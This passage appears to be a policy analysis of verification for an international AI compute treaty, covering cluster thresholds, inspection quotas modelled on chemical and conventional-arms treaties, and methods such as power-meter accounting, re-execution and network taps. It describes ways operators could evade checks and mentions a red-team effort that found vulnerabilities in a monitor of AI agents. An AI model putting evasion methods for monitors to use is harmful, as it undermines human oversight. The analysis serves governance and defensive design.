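All these numbers depend on how efficiently developers turn compute into capability, and they are getting better at it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. The smallest cluster worth watching shrinks at the same rate:

cluster size after *t* years = 16 ÷ 3*ᵗ*

The number of chips needed for the same capability falls to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two, and about one after two and a half. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

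More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly estimates how fast compute requirements fell by finding models that reached a given level of estimated capability with less compute than any earlier model. The results range from a twofold to a 400-fold reduction a year, with a median of about tenfold. The researchers had few data points and call the method quite unreliable. MIRI also says recent data appear to show a trend much faster than threefold.

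| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cluster after one year | Time until 16 chips become one |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 chips | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 chips | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 chips | 14 months |
| 400-fold | less than one chip | 5 to 6 months |

The 400-fold figure comes from the extreme end of a small sample, so it is a poor basis for planning a treaty. But the choice between threefold and tenfold matters a great deal, because at tenfold the threshold would be obsolete before the second annual review.

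Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind current chatbots, by itself cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold. Another invention of that size, which might come without warning, would let about two chips do the work of the 16-chip cluster.

The threefold rate may overstate how quickly small clusters become dangerous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the move from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes give larger savings in larger training runs, and the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so some of what looks like steady invention may be a by-product of bigger runs. If so, a treaty that stopped training runs from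 growing would also slow the erosion of its own thresholds. However, the evidence relies on extrapolation and covers the years before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

Cheaper hardware, by contrast, is a reason to raise the threshold. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips, but not for falling prices. At that rate, 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $135,000 in 2030. A fixed threshold intended to exclude hobbyists would gradually include some of them.

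A regulator could keep lowering the threshold for a while, but not indefinitely. Scher and colleagues accept that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

The draft's solution is to restrict research into better training methods and to let monitored training runs use only techniques on an approved list. These restrictions are among its most intrusive parts, and they follow directly from the aim of a long halt. A milder agreement could omit them, but its declaration threshold would then keep a given capability out of undeclared clusters for only a few years. That might be enough if the purpose is to give governments early warning of each new generation of models.

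### Who can move the threshold, and in which direction?

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can propose new thresholds at any time. If waiting would be a security risk, its director-general can change the training limits or the cluster-size threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. All parties also meet every three years to review the agreement. To tell whether the thresholds are still adequate, the technical body would test whether models trained with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP were becoming more capable for the same compute.

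The emergency power is important because a threefold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold in the three years between conferences. The consensus rule protects against pressure to relax the limits, as Scher and colleagues say, but it also lets either country block a tighter limit. A government with many small clusters, or with a promising training method that its rival lacks, might have reason to do so. One remedy would be to write an automatic reduction into the treaty, for example by a third each year, and let the council cancel it only by consensus, so that either country could veto the cancellation.

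Erben and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that the European Union raise its threshold as the frontier advances, so that it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They expect the training compute of leading models to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold would catch more and more models. Their forecasts for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 with uncertainty included, and a regulator can't examine 2,000 models properly. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring in many older models that pose little risk.

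The proposals disagree because their thresholds serve different purposes. MIRI wants to keep a particular level of capability out of reach, and reaching that level takes less compute over time. Erben and colleagues want to identify the leading models each year, which use increasing amounts of compute. An inspectorate could need both kinds of threshold. The threshold for the heaviest inspections could rise with the frontier so that inspectors are not overwhelmed, while the declaration threshold stayed the same or fell. Declarations take less work than inspections, and a model that could help with a cyberattack remains dangerous even when better models exist.

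Erben and colleagues compare three ways of making revisions:

- **Tie the threshold to the frontier**, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. The adjustment is automatic, but it ignores better algorithms, and a leading developer could influence the threshold through what it disclosed.
- **Review the threshold on fixed dates**, once or twice a year. This leaves time to consult experts, but developers could time their projects around the reviews. A six-monthly review would also have to allow in advance for a doubling of training compute.
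- **Give a permanent expert body the job of assessing it continuously.** This responds fastest and builds up expertise, but developers have less certainty about the rules.

They tentatively favour the permanent body. The first method looks especially weak in a treaty between rivals, because the country with the largest training run would effectively set the rule for everyone else. A permanent body is the best of the three for such a treaty too, though its independence would be limited if the major powers kept a veto, as MIRI's draft shows.

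### Declaring the largest sites first

Countries don't have to declare everything at once. In their notes to the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest an option in which clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents are due within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. A more detailed schedule in their appendix moves faster:

| Deadline | Clusters that authorities should have found and begun monitoring |
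|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 |
| Year 2 | Above 16 |

Large clusters come first because they can reach the training limits soonest, are the easiest to find, and hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues fit a statistical distribution to data on known AI supercomputers and find that starting with the largest clusters would bring most chips under monitoring quickly, even though most clusters would be monitored later.

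The schedule is hard to reconcile with the draft's main text, which requires a complete register within 120 days. Owners would have to report by then, but authorities might take until the end of the second year to find unreported clusters of 16 to 100 chips. The first register would almost certainly omit some of these small clusters, and other governments shouldn't treat every omission as cheating.

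With staged registration, the worst case in each period is a cluster just under the size that authorities have already covered. On MIRI's assumptions, a cluster of 10,000 chips running until day 10 would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as would one of 1,000 chips running until day 100. One of 100 chips running for two years would perform about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Staging would therefore weaken the ban at first, because each total exceeds its 10²⁴ FLOP threshold and would be enough to train a model on the scale of gpt-oss-120B. But all three are far below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a single unregistered cluster still couldn't match the largest training runs of 2025 with the same algorithms. A country that secretly combined several such clusters could do more, if distributed training works well enough.

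The greater danger is that a delay gives governments time to hide chips. A country could split a 12,000-chip data centre into parts before inspectors arrived and claim that each was too small to require declaration. The draft forbids splitting clusters to avoid the rules, and it would send inspectors to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. Those measures would work best if other governments already knew where the large clusters were. Scher and colleagues therefore want countries to start tracking their own clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and gathering intelligence on other countries' clusters, before the agreement takes effect.

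## How have other treaties scaled inspections to declared holdings?

Two arms control treaties base the number of routine inspections on what each country declares. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers thousands of civilian plants whose equipment could make weapons ingredients. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. The chemical treaty caps inspections of lower-risk plants at 20 a year per country, while the CFE quota keeps rising with a country's holdings.

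### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by risk. Schedule 1 consists mostly of chemical weapons such as sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some civilian uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene in bulk. A fourth class covers plants that make other organic chemicals, with stricter rules if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons.

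Below Schedule 1, the amount of a chemical that a site handles in a year determines whether its government must declare it and whether inspectors can make routine visits. The Schedule 2 figures in this table come from the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, part of the treaty, and the Schedule 3 figures from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's copy of the same annex:

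| Class of chemical | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals in general | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

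The gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds matters most in Schedule 2. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, lists 457 declarable Schedule 2 sites in its report for 2024, of which only 229 were large enough for routine inspection (OPCW, 2025). In the fourth class, where most plants have the same threshold for declaration and inspection, 4,441 of 4,617 sites were open to inspection. If an AI treaty used Schedule 2's tenfold gap and required declarations above 1,000 H100-equivalents, routine inspections would start above 10,000.

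For Schedule 3 and the fourth class together, the treaty also limits how many visits a country can receive in a year. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the rule as the lower of two figures:

yearly ceiling = 20, or 3 + 5% of declared plant sites

A country with 100 such plants can receive at most eight visits. The formula reaches 20 at 340 plants, and further plants add nothing.

Schedule 2 has no national ceiling on inspections. Inspectors decide how often to return to each site based on its risk, which depends on the toxicity of its chemicals, the quantities it stores, its production capacity and how easily it could switch to making weapons. They can stay for 96 hours, compared with 24 at a lower-risk plant. Under the rules for each of Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and the fourth class, a site can receive at most two routine inspections a year.

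OPCW's figures for 2024 show how unevenly this spreads the inspectors:

| Class | Sites open to inspection | Visits | Share visited | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

At that rate, inspectors would visit the average plant in the fourth class about once every 32 years and the average Schedule 2 site once every five or six years.

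### How the OPCW chooses plants

The ceiling only sets a maximum, and a weighted lottery decides which lower-risk plants inspectors visit. The method has changed a great deal. According to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), the OPCW at first drew a country, with equal chances for all, and then drew a plant within it. A plant in a country with four plants was therefore 75 times as likely to be chosen as one in a country with 300. Sengupta (2018) writes that the treaty's members had much debated the selection method over the preceding decade.

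Since 2008 the OPCW has drawn plants for inspection directly, weighting the draw by geography and by each plant's characteristics. OPCW (2011) sets out the version in use from 2012, under which countries with relatively many plants can expect more inspections than countries with few. Each site's score is the product of several factors, including its main activities, its range of output, whether inspectors have been there before, and the number of plants on the site raised to the power 1.5. A site with four plants therefore scores eight times as much as an otherwise identical site with one.

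Some visits still go to small countries because a 2011 guideline calls for visiting at least 50%, and preferably 60%, of countries with inspectable sites each year. OPCW (2023) found that its method met the lower target for 2022 but missed the higher one, assuming 162 visits to fourth-class plants. The budget that year covered only 110 such visits.

Limits on funding and travel have constrained inspections more than the national ceilings have. Inspectors made 241 industry visits a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and 200 in 2024. India cites a plan for 210 visits in 2026 and urges a return to 241 in 2027 in its statement to the other members, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). The British government supports the same total in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (UK government,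 2026).

Public complaints are mostly about the total number of inspections and how they are split between classes. India (2026) insists that members change the split only by consensus and without weakening inspections. Chinese diplomats said in October 2025 that they still had concerns about the number of industry inspections, but gave no details (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题10(e)“2026-2027双年度项目和预算”下所作的发言*). China has the world's largest chemical industry, and in 2024 it received its 500th industry inspection, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. That averages about 18 or 19 a year across all classes since the treaty took effect. If China has declared more than 340 lower-risk plants, as seems likely, it can receive no more visits to them than a country with exactly 340.

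The inspections have been better at correcting paperwork than at exposing violations. In 2024, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" but asked for more information on 108 of the 200 declarations they checked, and they made three visits to plants that would have been exempt if declared correctly. Trade records were worse, with discrepancies between the two countries' figures for 567 of the 807 international transfers above the declaration threshold. An AI inspectorate should expect similar discrepancies in chip registers, which would make smuggling harder to spot.

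Routine visits also do little to uncover what a government leaves out of its declaration. In 2024, OPCW staff were still trying to resolve gaps in Syria's initial declaration, eleven years after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Tanks and regiments

The CFE treaty let each of the two blocs keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 6,800 combat aircraft, among other limits (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet*, 2022). Governments sent their own inspectors to check each other instead of relying on a body like the OPCW.

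Inspection quotas were contentious from the beginning. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation* (2008) is a decision analysis that predates the treaty, despite its catalogue date. It treats the number of inspections per country as an important unresolved issue. The negotiators settled on a quota equal to a percentage of each country's *objects of verification*. Most of these are military units, such as regiments or air wings, that hold weapons the treaty limits. Storage sites, repair units, training establishments and military airfields can also count.

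The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, a copy of the treaty's inspection rules, gives four successive quotas for inspections of declared sites:

- 20% of a country's objects during the first 120 days, when inspectors checked the opening declarations
- 10% in each of the next three years, while countries reduced their weapons
- 20% over another 120 days, to check the reduced forces
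- 15% a year from then on

A country with 200 objects therefore had to accept up to 30 inspections a year in the long run. Every country had to accept at least one. The protocol also allowed challenge inspections of areas outside the declared sites. In the final phase, these could equal up to 23% of the declared-site quota, and each one counted toward that quota.

No country had to accept more than half of its yearly inspection quota from a single inspecting country. This stopped one rival from using the whole quota. In an AI treaty with only two heavily inspected countries, the same rule could leave half of each country's quota unused unless other countries had the expertise to carry out inspections.

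The system worked for years. The parties conducted several thousand inspections, and by March 1995 NATO countries had made 90% of the weapons reductions due that November, while the eastern group had made 70%. But the treaty set its limits for two blocs, one of which had collapsed before ratification was complete. At Istanbul on 19 November 1999, the members agreed to replace the bloc limits. The text of this adaptation appears in *Consolidated text of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2001), published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series.

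The adaptation never took effect because NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped accepting inspections. It left the treaty in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it. The dispute was about troops, NATO's enlargement and outdated limits. The quota formula doesn't seem to have been a major cause, but it also couldn't prevent Russia from ending inspections.

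### The two formulas in an AI treaty

Imagine two countries, Norvia with 300 declared clusters and Teska with four. Suppose every cluster is large enough for inspection, and treat one cluster as equivalent to one chemical plant or one military unit. The formulas then give these yearly maximums, except that the first and third European quotas cover 120 days:

| Formula | Norvia (300 clusters) | Teska (4 clusters) |
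|---|---|---|
| Chemical ceiling | 18 visits (6% of clusters) | 3 visits (75%) |
| European quota, first and third periods | 60 visits (20%) | 1 visit (25%) |
| European quota, reduction years | 30 visits (10%) | 1 visit (25%) |
| European quota, long run | 45 visits (15%) | 1 visit (25%) |

Norvia has 75 times as many clusters as Teska and, under the long-run European quota, gets 45 times as many visits. Visits are therefore roughly proportional to clusters, and Teska's rate is higher only because the treaty guarantees at least one visit. Above that minimum, countries would face the same 15% rate regardless of how many clusters they had.

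The chemical ceiling gives Norvia only six times as many visits as Teska. The imbalance comes from the fixed allowance of three visits, which makes up nearly all of Teska's total and a sixth of Norvia's. The cap of 20 visits doesn't apply at 300 clusters.

As Norvia grows, the cap begins to limit visits. With 1,000 clusters, the percentage part of the formula would allow 53 visits, but the cap reduces that to 20, or 2% of clusters. With 3,000 clusters, the same 20 visits would cover only 0.7%. The European quota would allow 150 visits for 1,000 clusters and 450 for 3,000. An absolute cap therefore gives the country with the most sites the fewest inspections per site, which is the opposite of what a capacity-scaled treaty is meant to do.

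A cap still protects the inspectorate's budget, and it may reassure a large country that its companies won't face endless visits. It works in the chemical treaty because it applies only to the lower-risk classes, where a missed visit to an ordinary plant usually matters little. An AI agreement that required safety tests could likewise cap inspections of small clusters and leave inspections of the largest uncapped. A cap would suit a halt like MIRI's less well, because most of the mid-sized clusters that could be used to break its training limit would go unvisited for years.

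### Counting chips instead of buildings

Both formulas count sites or units, which is reasonable if these are broadly similar in size, as regiments fairly are. AI clusters can range from MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents to 100,000 or more, so counting them equally would send most inspectors to places that hold few of the chips.

To see how much this matters, suppose Norvia's clusters hold 1.5 million H100-equivalents and Teska's hold 100,000, with the sizes shown below. The inspectorate can make 46 visits a year, the combined total under the long-run European quota, and chooses clusters by lottery across both countries. The table gives the average number of visits to each group under three ways of weighting the lottery:

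| Group of clusters | Every cluster equal | By H100-equivalents | By square root of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvia: 10 clusters of 100,000 | 1.5 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Norvia: 40 clusters of 10,000 | 6.1 | 11.5 | 14.6 |
| Norvia: 250 clusters of 400 | 37.8 | 2.9 | 18.3 |
| Teska: 1 cluster of 97,000 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Teska: 3 clusters of 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If every cluster has an equal chance of being inspected, 82% of the visits go to Norvia's smallest clusters, which hold about 6% of the two countries' capacity. The average wait for a visit to Teska's large site would be more than six years, although the site holds 97% of the country's chips.

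Weighting by H100-equivalents fixes both problems. Norvia's ten largest clusters and Teska's cluster each get almost three visits a year. Teska's share of all visits rises to 6%, matching its share of capacity. But each of Norvia's 250 smallest clusters would wait about 87 years for a visit, so their operators could reasonably assume they would never be inspected.

Basing the chance of a visit on the square root of capacity is a compromise. A cluster with 100 times the capacity is ten times as likely to be visited, so inspectors visit the largest sites about once a year and Norvia's smallest about once every 14 years. Another option is to weight most visits by capacity and choose the rest at random from small clusters. A treaty with a low training limit would give less weight to large sites.

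If drafters adopted capacity weighting, they would have to drop the chemical treaty's limit of two routine visits per site, which would cut visits to the ten largest Norvian clusters from about 29 to 20. They could keep the treaty's practice of asking for output in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Similar ranges for chips would let inspectors assign approximate weights without publishing each company's exact holdings.

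Weighting also removes an incentive to merge sites on paper. If Norvia merged its 300 clusters into 30 without removing any chips, its long-run European quota would fall from 45 visits to four or five, while a quota based on H100-equivalents would stay the same.

Scaling inspections to declared holdings doesn't stop an operator from moving chips before inspectors arrive. A chemical reactor is hard to relocate during the 120 hours' notice that the OPCW gives a lower-risk plant, but 1,000 H100s fit in 125 standard servers, which a few lorries could probably carry away. An operator could also stop a forbidden training run and delete its files within minutes. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need to give shorter notice, or have records that the operator couldn't alter afterwards.

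Remote access causes a different difficulty, because a Teskan company could rent 50,000 chips in Norvia without adding anything to Teska's declared capacity. The CFE treaty dealt with a similar mismatch when an army kept forces in another country. Inspections of those forces counted against the quota of the country that owned them, and both governments supplied escorts. An AI treaty could count visits to American-owned data centres abroad against the American quota, so that they didn't use up a small host country's quota. But army units belong to one country for years, whereas a cloud company can give the same chips to a new customer every hour, so visit quotas would have to depend on who owns or hosts the chips rather than who uses them.

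## What would inspectors do at each level?

The inspection level determines what inspectors may do during a visit, while a visit quota sets how often they come. The levels below combine parts of several proposals, drawn mainly from MIRI's draft treaty and the surveys of verification methods by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. Each level includes the duties of the levels beneath it.

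| Level | What inspectors get | Claim they can test | What they could miss | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nil return | A statement that the country has no covered clusters | No hidden clusters, but only as an assertion | Any hidden cluster | Yes |
| 2. Register | Lists of chips, sites and owners | No hidden clusters, by comparison with sales records | Everything the chips do | Yes |
| 3. Workload records | Job logs and remote data | Declared uses comply, if the logs are true | False logs | Logs yes, secure remote checks no |
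| 4. Periodic visits | Chip counts and serial numbers | Declared chips are still in place | Activity between visits | Yes |
| 5. Instruments | Camera, power and network data, plus re-runs of sampled jobs | Declared uses are accurate, and there are no undeclared ones | Small jobs and skilful fakes | Cameras and meters yes, the rest no |
| 6. Resident inspectors | Code and data before training starts | Declared uses comply | Dangers that nobody foresees | Yes, apart from reliable safety tests |
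| 7. Shutdown | Proof that the chips are off | No undeclared uses | A sudden restart | Yes |

An example site with 20,000 H100s in 2,500 standard servers shows what each level adds. A cloud company owns the site and rents the chips to an AI developer. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, the site could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which the draft bans training, in 14 hours. It would need about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law.

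### Returns, registers and chip counts

Before the chips arrive, the site is an empty building. If the country has no other clusters, it is at level 1, and its government files a nil return. The return proves nothing by itself, but it makes a hidden cluster a violation in its own right. Other governments then only have to show that the cluster exists, which is easier than showing what it was used for. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, some rules apply even to chips below the reporting size. Owners may not link them into a larger cluster or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring, and governments must make reasonable efforts to track sales.

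At level 2, the operator registers all 20,000 chips by serial number, and inspectors compare the list with the manufacturer's sales. If the manufacturer sold the operator 21,000, the operator has to account for the other 1,000, which are enough to break MIRI's training ban in 12 days. The comparison won't detect chips that were smuggled into the country and appear on neither list.

Scher and colleagues would also make the register easier to check by reducing the number of sites on it. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors might also need to be able to reach any registered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. A milder agreement with a threshold of 1,000 chips would cover far fewer sites and could probably leave these rules out.

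At level 3, the developer reports what the chips were doing. Suppose it logs one training run and a service that answers users' questions, with some chips idle for the last month. Inspectors can check that the jobs add up to the site's capacity, which is 1.8 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter, and can ask about anything odd. However, a false log can also add up to the right total. One easy precaution is to have the operator send in a *hash* of each day's records, which is a short code that anyone can calculate from a file but that reveals nothing useful about its contents. If the operator later alters the file, its hash will no longer match the one sent in.

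Level 4 brings inspectors into the building. They don't need to read all 20,000 serial numbers, because a random sample of servers gives good odds of noticing a large removal:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − share of servers missing)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of servers checked

If the operator had removed 125 of the 2,500 servers, or 5%, inspectors who checked 60 would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. They would also have to test some of the chips, in case the operator had left broken ones with the right labels. Cameras could guard against removals between counts, but inspectors who find every chip in place still don't know what the chips have been used for.

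### Accounting for compute with power meters

Level 5 tries to answer that question with *compute accounting*, the comparison of work done with work declared. In the version that uses power meters, the steps are:

1. Inspectors install sealed meters that record the electricity each group of servers uses.
2. The operator declares every job, with the number of chips it used and how long it ran.
3. Inspectors estimate how much electricity each job should have needed.
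4. They add up the estimates and compare the total with the meters.
5. They convert any excess into the largest amount of undeclared training it could have powered.

For the 20,000-chip site, the declared quarter might look like this. The wattages are illustrative.

| Declared use | Chip-days | Watts per chip | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 12,000 chips for 60 days | 720,000 | 600 | 10,368 MWh |
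| Answering users on 8,000 chips for 90 days | 720,000 | 400 | 6,912 MWh |
| 12,000 chips idle for 30 days | 360,000 | 100 | 864 MWh |
| Total | 1,800,000 | | 18,144 MWh |

If the meters recorded 20,000 megawatt-hours, the excess would be 1,856 megawatt-hours. A chip that trains a model when it should be idle uses an extra 500 watts, or 12 kilowatt-hours a day, so the excess could have powered about 155,000 chip-days of secret training. On MIRI's assumptions, that is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 13 times the limit above which the draft bans training.

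The method is much less useful when the violation is small. If the estimates could be wrong by 5%, an operator could hide about 900 megawatt-hours, enough for 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would hardly matter under an agreement with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is more than six times MIRI's limit. Inspectors could detect a single run at 10²⁴ FLOP on this site only if the whole calculation were accurate to about 0.8%. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that small-scale uses could go undetected within such sensors' margin of error.

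An operator could also cheat without using any unexplained electricity. Suppose it says the declared training run achieved 30% of the chips' peak speed when it really achieved 50%. The run then needed only 432,000 of the 720,000 chip-days in the log, leaving 288,000 for something else, and the meters would show nothing unusual. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently a competent engineer could have run each job. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with predicting a job's power use from its code and the design of the cluster.

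### Running part of the work again

Power readings can't establish that the declared jobs were real. For that, inspectors would re-run samples of the work, a method called *partial re-execution*. For the 60-day training run, it could work as follows:

1. The operator saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's parameters, every 86 minutes, or 1,000 times in all. It sends the inspectorate a hash of each checkpoint and of the code and data used since the last one.
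2. When the run is over, inspectors choose some of the 1,000 segments at random.
3. For each chosen segment, the operator loads the starting checkpoint, the code and the data into a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both governments have physically secured.
4. The trusted cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the training and compares its result with the next checkpoint.

The odds of catching false segments are the same as for missing servers. If 5% of the segments were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time. If only 1% were false, the chance would fall to about 45%. Repeating 60 segments takes 6% of the original computation, or 43,200 chip-days, so a trusted cluster of 500 similar chips would need 86 days to check this one run. That seems feasible for a few dozen large sites, but not for every cluster on MIRI's register.

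Re-execution and power accounting depend on each other. An operator who passed every re-run might still have done a second, undeclared job, and one whose electricity use matched the log might have invented the jobs in it. Baker and colleagues describe several problems that engineers need to solve before the combination would work against a determined government:

- An operator might write code and data that pass the re-run but conceal a different purpose. Inspectors have no reliable test for such fakes yet.
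- The same job can give slightly different results on different chips, especially when a model is answering questions. Inspectors must be able to tell this variation from a false report.
- The operator has to store sensitive data, including users' conversations, for long enough that inspectors can ask for a sample.
- Nobody has built the trusted clusters.
- Engineers still have to design or select suitable sensors, and make server enclosures that show whether anyone has opened them.

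### Network taps and near-term designs

*Network taps*, devices that copy the data passing between machines, provide a more detailed record. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a design that engineers could add to existing data centres with parts already on the market. The taps would turn everything they captured into hashes and send only the hashes to the inspectorate, while the operator kept the original data. Later, the inspectorate would pick a time interval at random and require the operator to load the original data from that interval into a sealed computer room with no outside connection. Software there would check the data against the rules and release an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

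The proposal assumes that each government distrusts every chip the other has made. Its taps would therefore have very simple, fixed circuits, and devices from separate suppliers would calculate the same hashes and check one another. Guards and cameras would record who entered the building and which machines they touched. The proposal aims to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, this site's 20,000 chips cost $625 million, so the limit would be about $62 million, and ideally about $6 million.

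Random checks can deter a government that wants to cheat while staying in the treaty, even if each check has only a modest chance of catching it, because the government has to avoid detection every time. False alarms may be the harder problem. A hash could fail to match because of tampering, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, and a government that cheated could always blame a bug. The draft calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, that would require further disclosures until investigators can attribute the mismatch to error or malice, but it doesn't yet specify one.

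The proposal also argues that inspectors need evidence of each individual job, because knowing a site's total training FLOP, or its split between training and ordinary use, isn't enough to catch covert development. This seems right for a rule about which models a company may run, or for what purpose. For a ban on very large training runs, totals could be enough, because a 10²⁶ FLOP run would use about 65% of the 20,000-chip site's quarterly computing capacity.

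These systems are not close to deployment. The network-tap design is at version 0.2, and its author wants criticism on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. A related device is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, saves copies of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can reach. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test this device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on governance mechanisms inside chips and still expected secure versions to take two to five years.

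A 2026 test of a different sort of monitor shows why governments shouldn't trust such systems until someone has attacked them. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. A national government trying to defeat an inspectorate's monitors would have far more people and time.

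### Six layers of evidence

Because any one of these methods might fail, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Each layer, if complete, could in principle test all four claims about a country's compute without the other layers.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness | Where it fits on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Gives the fullest view of what a chip does | Chip suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners might have to replace insecure chips | Levels 3 and 5 |
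| Network taps | Engineers can add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip | Level 5 |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Engineers can add them to existing chips | Analysis probably needs separate trusted clusters | Level 5 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and nearly ready | A government might need only a few loyal accomplices | Every level |
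| Staff interviews | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie convincingly | Every level |
| National intelligence | One country can do it alone | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings | Every level |

The layers are not fully independent. Taps and power meters would both rely on trusted clusters and on guards at the data centre, so a government that corrupted the guards might defeat both. The three human layers don't have that weakness, which is a good reason to keep them even if the technical methods improve.

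### Resident inspectors and shutdown

At level 6, inspectors work at the site permanently and the developer needs their approval before it trains a model. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, this applies to runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer must submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be there in person and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on the approved list. Once training starts, the technical body can ask for checkpoints and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

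Prior approval is essential under such a low limit because the 20,000-chip site would complete a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP in about seven hours, probably before anyone had evaluated a checkpoint. An agreement that allowed frontier training could depend more on supervision during the run, since a 58-day run at the same site would leave time for several rounds of tests.

Approval is only as reliable as the inspectors' judgement. Even with complete access to the code, two inspectors can't confidently predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can't see what is happening at other sites. Complete access also raises the question of how to protect the developer's secrets, especially at military sites.

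If inspectors can't tell what a site's chips are doing, the remaining option is level 7, in which the operator turns the chips off and inspectors confirm that they stay off. Article VII of MIRI's draft covers verifying how chips are used. Scher and colleagues explain that monitoring would begin by establishing whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, and that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. They would allow chips to do permitted work, such as running old models, and want inspectors to verify that chips are off where operating them would be unsafe.

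Turning off a whole site makes power meters much more useful. In an active data centre, inspectors would struggle to notice a hidden job that used 0.8% of the electricity. In a site that should be drawing almost nothing, even 16 working H100s would add about 11 kilowatts, which an ordinary meter can detect. Checking a shutdown is therefore technically easy, but the shutdown itself is expensive because $625 million of hardware would earn nothing.

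A shutdown is also easy to reverse. *Breakout time* is the time a country needs to complete a forbidden activity once it decides to break the agreement. For the 20,000-chip site, it would be about 14 hours under MIRI's limit, plus the time to restart the machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the hardware so people could continue using existing models, and rely on other countries' willingness to intervene if someone restarts a site.

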